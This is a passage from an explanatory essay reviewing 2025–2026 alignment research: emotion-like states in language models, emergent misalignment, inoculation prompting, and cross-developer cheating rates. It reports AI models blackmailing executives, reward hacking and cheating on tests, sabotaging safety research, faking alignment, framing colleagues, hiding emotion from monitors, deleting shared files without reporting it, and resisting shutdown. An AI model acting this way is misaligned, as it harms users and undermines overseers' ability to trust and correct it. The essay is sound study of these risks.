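| More "calm" | Less blackmail and less reward hacking |
| Less "calm" | More reward hacking, often with emotional outbursts, and extreme responses in the blackmail tests |
| Moderately more "angry" | More blackmail |
| Much more "angry" | The model tells the whole company about the affair instead of using it as a threat |
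| Less "nervous" | More blackmail |

A lower blackmail rate does not always mean better conduct. In the results for anger, a very angry model may blackmail less because it wastes its leverage, but the executive is no better off.

Nervousness seems to have the opposite effect to desperation. Anthropic suggests that reducing nervousness removed the model's hesitation. This resembles an old worry about people such as Damasio's patients, that losing a feeling can mean losing a restraint. Suppose desperation makes the hospital's assistant 10 percentage points more likely to falsify the waiting list, and nervousness makes it 15 points less likely. Removing only the desperation would help, but removing both would make falsification 5 points more likely.

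The experiments altered one state at a time, so they don't show how a model would behave with no emotion-like states. Such a model might lose both its reasons for misconduct and its restraints against it. But reducing nervousness did not make this model safer, so designers can't assume that less emotion always will.

Strengthening a model's positive emotion-like states may not be a general solution either. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April 2026, describes the same rise in desperation during repeated failure, followed by a drop when the model cheated on the test. But for a separate kind of misconduct, strengthening positive emotions led to more destructive actions, and strengthening negative ones led to fewer. Whether an emotion helps therefore seems to depend on the situation, as it does for people.

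### Training a model to hide emotion

A model can have an emotion-like state without expressing it. In Anthropic's programming tests, steering Claude toward desperation increased its cheating about as much as reducing its calm did, but its written reasoning sometimes remained composed and methodical, with no sign of desperation. Developers worried by a model's distress might train it to stop expressing any. Anthropic warns that training against emotional expression could leave the states in place and teach the model to hide them, and that this habit of concealment could spread to other matters.

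The theory that models play characters gives a reason to expect this. If we met someone who was warm and personable but claimed to have no emotions, we would probably think they were hiding them. *The Persona Selection Model* predicts that a language model trained to deny having emotions will draw the same conclusion about the Assistant. Training it to respond eagerly to abusive users could similarly lead it to infer that the Assistant is frustrated and lying about it. If developers instead did little to train emotional expression, the model would probably imitate whatever was common in its pretraining text, so its expressions would not necessarily be sincere.

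The best evidence on whether such training hides emotions comes from Google's Gemma models, which display distress unusually often. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models puzzles and questions, then repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. After seven rejections of its answers to an impossible puzzle, Gemma 27B scored 5 or more in over 70% of conversations, with replies ranging from abject apologies to incoherent shouting. Google's Gemini models also displayed distress. The figure was below 1% for every model from another developer.

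Most of this difference seems to come from post-training. The pretrained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continued frustrated conversations in broadly similar ways, but post-training made Gemma more prone to distress and the other two less prone to it. A human-like trait can therefore come from human text and still depend heavily on post-training.

Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles, one calm and one frustrated, making the calm replies more likely. Highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3% across all their tests, including tests unrelated to numbers, and the model did as well as before on mathematics and reasoning. Training it only to imitate calm replies had not worked.

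Soligo and colleagues also checked whether training had reduced Gemma's distress or only hidden it. Changing just the last layers of the network, where its choice of words is finalized, did not reduce the distress much, while changing a few earlier layers worked almost as well as changing all of them. Measurements from the middle layers also showed less negative emotion than before, even when the model was processing very frustrated text. So training against emotional expression does not always teach a model to hide emotion. But Gemma's incoherent breakdowns suggest that it may be unable to control which emotions it expresses, and Soligo and colleagues think a more capable model might learn to hide an emotion such as anger toward a user and then act on it.

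The training also didn't teach Gemma to recover from frustration. When the researchers made it continue from an extremely frustrated passage, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated. The researchers would prefer developers to prevent the instability earlier in training. Anthropic similarly suggests adding examples of resilience and composed empathy to the pretraining text, so that the model learns healthier patterns.

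### Monitoring emotion-like states

If desperation can drive misconduct without appearing in the text, developers have a reason to measure it directly. Anthropic proposes monitoring emotion vectors during training and use and examining a model's outputs more closely when desperation or panic spikes. Desperation can arise in many situations, so measuring it might help detect kinds of misconduct that nobody anticipated.

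The monitor would have to distinguish the Assistant's state from the states of people whose words it reads. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector first became active when Claude read the executive's pleading emails. A hospital that used the same measurement would get an alarm whenever a desperate patient wrote in. It could do better by taking the reading just before the Assistant begins its answer. Sofroniew and colleagues found that readings at that point correlated only weakly (0.11) with readings at the end of the user's message. Readings just before the answer had a correlation of 0.87 with the answer's emotional tone, compared with 0.59 for readings from the user's message.

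Even a good monitor for desperation would miss misconduct that has other causes. For example, the model that blackmailed more when it was less nervous might not have set off an alarm for panic. A developer could also watch for unusually low nervousness, but would first need to know which states restrain a model in which situations.

The measurements could also become less reliable once developers act on them. The essay *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare* warns that Anthropic risks optimizing the measures themselves by relying on models' self-reports and internal emotion readings. The essay is about model welfare, but the same problem affects safety. If developers keep whichever version of a model shows the least desperation, they may select one whose desperation the vector doesn't detect.

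### Other models

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main dimension along which the emotion vectors varied correlated with people's ratings of valence at 0.81, and the second correlated with their ratings of arousal at 0.66. The case for monitoring these states would be stronger if other models had similar ones.

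van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the analysis on two small models whose workings anyone can inspect. They found the valence pattern in both, with correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. Arousal was weaker and depended on which model had written the stories. It reached 0.45 with stories by Gemma but only 0.21 with stories by Apertus, so some of what researchers find in a model may come from the text they use to look for it.

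Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed Anthropic's method more closely, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell tested Gemma 2 27B after pretraining but before any training to act as an assistant. Valence again correlated with human ratings, at 0.72. Arousal correlated at 0.67, but only with all 171 emotions and in the later layers, so Hollowell did not count it as replicated. The result supports the idea that these patterns come from pretraining. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar arrangement in three other models.

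An arrangement that places similar emotions close together is weak evidence that emotions affect a model's behavior. Hollowell found much of this arrangement in the numbers that Gemma assigns to individual words before it processes them in context. A model could therefore place "joy" near "delight" simply because people use the words in similar ways.

Steering experiments provide better evidence, but those done outside Anthropic have mostly measured what models say. According to *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026), adding emotion vectors made Qwen and Llama models express eight basic emotions more strongly. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* used a German voter questionnaire. Positive emotions moved one model's answers to the left and negative emotions moved them to the right, while two other models' answers barely changed.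 Neither study tested blackmail or cheating, so the evidence that emotion-like states cause misconduct still comes from Anthropic's models.

### Emotion without character

Even if every model had such states, they might not amount to character in the ethical sense. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues from Aristotle that virtue requires a stable disposition to feel the right things, toward the right objects and at the right times. An emotion can fit its situation well or badly, but it can't be true or false as a belief can. The hospital's assistant might reasonably be alarmed when a very sick patient has no appointment, but desperation over a missed target would not fit. An emotion vector doesn't show whether the emotion fits the situation.

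Zare thinks a system would need three further things to have a character of its own. It would have to regulate something like a body, so that events were good or bad for it. It would need continuity over time, so that its emotions could form a history. And it would need a model of itself that tied this history to lasting values. Current language models fall short, in Zare's view, because their emotion-like states influence what they do but don't belong to a lasting agent. The Assistant may have recognizable traits, as a fictional character like Hamlet does, without having character in Aristotle's sense.

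Zare doesn't claim to prove that no other design could work, and accepts that a system could meet all three conditions and still have a stable but terrible character. The first condition would also give a machine something to lose, as Man and Damasio proposed, and therefore a reason to resist being switched off. So developers who want a safe assistant may not want one that could be virtuous in Aristotle's sense.

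Zare's standard for testing conduct could still apply. Approved answers show only that a model behaved well under the conditions tested. Zare would also ask whether its dispositions remain stable when researchers disturb its internal states, put it in unfamiliar situations or change its incentives. By that standard, the early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly, because slightly reducing its nervousness made it blackmail people more often.

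## Evidence that training decides, 2025 to 2026

According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmails because Anthropic trained it on invented scenarios much like the blackmail tests. Results like this support the third position in the dispute, which holds that neither rationality nor human-likeness aligns a system. Rationality is a kind of competence and human-likeness a kind of temperament, and either can serve a good or bad goal.

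A researcher who works on loosely human-like AI has defended this position in online discussions. The researcher argues that people are not aligned by default, so a machine that reasons and learns like a person gains only abilities, and somebody must still give it a goal. On this view, psychopaths show what human thinking is like without the mechanisms that produce empathy. People with ordinary feelings have also taken part in slavery and genocide, sometimes because they believed lies about the victims or because refusing would have endangered their families. The researcher also doubts that it matters much which type of agent is easier to align, since companies will probably build whichever type works first.

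Rational agents also need a goal, which rationality doesn't supply. With a better goal, the hospital's consistent assistant would find appointments as efficiently as it now deletes patients. Training methods don't supply the goal either. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods based on human preferences technically work the same way whichever values those preferences express.

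If this position is right, the same starting model should behave very differently depending on how developers train it. Several groups have tested this.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to programming, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behavior had led to worse behavior elsewhere.

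Training on data other than insecure code can also do this. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three versions of a model, each given extra training on harmful material about a different subject. Each version answered 168 unrelated prompts eight times. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for the version trained on medicine, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports.

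Most of these experiments use training examples written by other AI systems. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also used answers that people had posted to chemistry questions online. Training on the most downvoted answers made models broadly misaligned, and training on the most upvoted answers did too, to a lesser degree. Some of the misalignment may therefore come from further training of any kind, which can overwrite what a model learned in earlier safety training.

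Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models learn broad misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment. A model that gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves well has to learn an exception.

Mixing in good examples does not always solve the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to standard questions such as how to make a quick buck. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip.

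The effect was larger with insecure code. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the training examples, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned. But when the researchers asked it to format its answers as Python code, 25.0% were misaligned. Training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations afterwards did not fully remove the problem. A hospital's assistant could therefore pass tests on ordinary patient questions and still behave badly when it fills in a form that resembles its training examples.

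### Learning to cheat

Developers rarely train a model on bad answers deliberately, but they may reward cheating by accident. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which had learned to reward hack on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and pretend to be aligned. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3, a model anyone can download.

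Researchers gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. They also hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for passing. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating almost every time by the end.

Jose and Stastny next tested the model in situations unrelated to programming. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misalignment. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could frame a human colleague for breaking securities law, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat.

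Changing the instructions prevented most of this. During training, Jose and Stastny told some copies of the model that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". These copies still learned to cheat, but elsewhere they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same thing with this method, called inoculation prompting. What a model learns from a rewarded action seems to depend on what the action means in context, just as a student can learn to pick locks in a locksmithing class without learning to be a criminal.

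Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model this attitude in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended this view in debates, so developers who had only asked its opinion would have thought the method had worked. But once it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

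Inoculation prompting may not be reliable either. Jose and Stastny mention another replication in which it had no measurable benefit. Dubiński and colleagues found that it removed misconduct on standard tests, but that instructions similar in form to the original could bring the misconduct back, even if they meant the opposite. The problem was smaller when models learned from their own answers or from examples that included reasoning.

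What a model encounters after training also affects whether it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This resembles the way people go along with their peers, and it happened without any change to the models' training. So training may determine how susceptible a model is to bad examples, but not what it will do in every situation.

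### Text about AI

Pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI, including stories in which machines turn against people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects a model's behavior. They trained four models from scratch with the same design, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and varied only the text about AI.

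They then described situations to the models and asked them to choose between two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the goals its developers specified or to the AI's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training. The second column covers situations like those in the added documents, and the third covers situations the documents left out.

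| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the text. Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, perhaps because many of the good examples described an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. A model trained on almost no text about AI has no such examples to follow.

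Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the usual text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on extra good examples. The model trained on extra bad examples also ended up better aligned than the one trained on the usual text. Tice and colleagues suggest that including more bad behavior in early training may make that behavior easier for later training to target.

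Tice and colleagues tested small models choosing between two written options, and pretraining was too expensive for them to repeat each run. The good examples also did not protect models from emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined whether the effects extend to larger models with much more reinforcement learning. The effects lasted in multiple-choice tests and conversations, but did not consistently extend to tasks in which a model acts on its own.

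### Training with reasons

Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of stopping Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before any extra training, it did one of these things in 22% of tests.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant with a strong goal declined an unethical way to achieve it. Misconduct fell only to 15%. Training on new examples, in which the assistant also declined but more often explained its ethical reasons, reduced misconduct to about 3%. The results were similar when the two sets were the same size, so the improvement did not come simply from using more examples.

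In another set of examples, less like the tests, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. This set worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times larger, and the resulting model also did better in a broader assessment of its conduct. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%.

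They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. With enough of both, blackmail fell from 65% to 19% in one set of tests, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, at least when that training also rewarded harmless behavior. In 2026, OpenAI reported that adding a small amount of training on beneficial traits to an otherwise standard mix improved a model's conduct more broadly.

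These experiments show that the same model can behave very differently after different training. They give less clear evidence on whether temperament matters, because some of the stories taught temperament. Many showed an AI setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues think these psychological skills helped, but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

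Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. Leading models also continued to misbehave in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which models sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

### Cheating across developers

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing comparisons of models from many developers. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

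OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These language models all learned from human text, and the last three share a developer, so neither factor determines how often a model cheats.

The comparison can't show that training caused these differences. The models differ in size and ability, and a more capable model may finish a task honestly where a weaker one gets stuck and looks for a shortcut. The averages also don't show where a model cheats. A model that always cheated in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would be much easier to guard against than one that cheated 8% of the time in every scenario, but both would score 8%.

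### How the type of agent could still matter

Even if training has all these effects, the type of agent could still matter if it influences what an agent learns from training and how long the lesson lasts. Two agents might turn out differently after the same training, just as two children can respond differently to the same punishment.

Tice and colleagues' models turned out differently after identical post-training. So did the four open models on which the UK AI Security Institute repeated MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that these models consistently learned to cheat, but that broader misconduct appeared only in some models and some runs. The variation between runs suggests that chance also plays a part.

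Zhang and colleagues found another sign that a model's starting point matters. They used a model's internal activity before narrow training to predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmful its answers to different questions would be afterward. This helps identify which questions a particular model will answer badly, but it doesn't show which type of model is safer.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) studied more directly how earlier training affects later learning. The models acted as dispatchers in a fictional world and chose which ship to send on a trading run. Some first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. All then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favored the same ship.

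When the charter and profit later conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. Both groups had trained on the same examples, but what each learned from them depended on its earlier training. A developer could not have predicted the difference from the later training alone.

The earlier lesson was fragile, however. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored profit over the charter, the first group followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation. In a version with reinforcement learning, some models quoted the charter in their reasoning and then chose the more profitable ship. Kutasov and colleagues' results may have lasted longer because their later training rewarded conduct that fitted the earlier lesson.

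Human-likeness could give both good and bad training broader effects. A model that has absorbed human ideas about character may generalize from a few bad answers to playing a villain, which would make small training errors more dangerous. The same ideas may let it learn good conduct from advice about someone else's dilemma. A model without them might learn only the specific behavior in its training examples, such as writing insecure code or giving good advice. Inoculation prompting also seems to require a model that can distinguish cheating from doing something with permission.

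Training and temperament are also hard to separate in a language model. Anthropic found that post-training made emotion-like states such as "gloomy" and "reflective" more active in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and made states such as "exasperated" less active. These states can affect how often the model cheats, so training may improve its behavior partly by changing its temperament.

Consistency could matter because an agent that consistently guards its current goal may only pretend that training has changed it. Tice and colleagues suggest that starting post-training with a model already close to the intended values might reduce this risk. For such an agent, the order of training would matter as well as its content, because training in good values might come after the agent has begun guarding other goals. An agent with weaker or less settled goals might be easier to change, whether for better or worse.

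None of these experiments compares a rational agent with a human-like one. Researchers could make that comparison by taking several copies of one pretrained model and training some to choose consistently however a question was worded, and others to show emotions and ordinary human inconsistencies. They would check that all the copies were equally capable, then give half of each type a sound goal and half a flawed one. The invented figures below show how often the agents might misbehave if training alone decided the outcome, and if the effect of training depended on the type of agent.

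| Agent and goal | Training alone decides | The two interact |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent, sound goal | 5% | 5% |
| Human-like, sound goal | 5% | 10% |
| Consistent, flawed goal | 50% | 70% |
| Human-like, flawed goal | 50% | 25% |

If the second pattern holds, developers should prefer the consistent agent when they are confident they can specify the right goal, and the human-like agent when they are less confident. The researchers could then test whether good training lasts by adding a small share of conflicting examples, as Baines and colleagues did, and seeing which type of agent changes more.

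The main difficulty is that researchers would have to train the copies to make them different. Stories that gave a model human emotions might also teach it kindness, and researchers could mistake the effect of the kindness for that of the emotions. They would therefore need several human-like versions, including anxious and spiteful ones. Even the consistent copies would have learned from human text, so they would be a poor test of Byrnes's prediction that agents relying on search instead of imitation will be ruthless. Testing that prediction would also require an agent trained by reinforcement alone, probably in a simple simulated world, since it could not read instructions.
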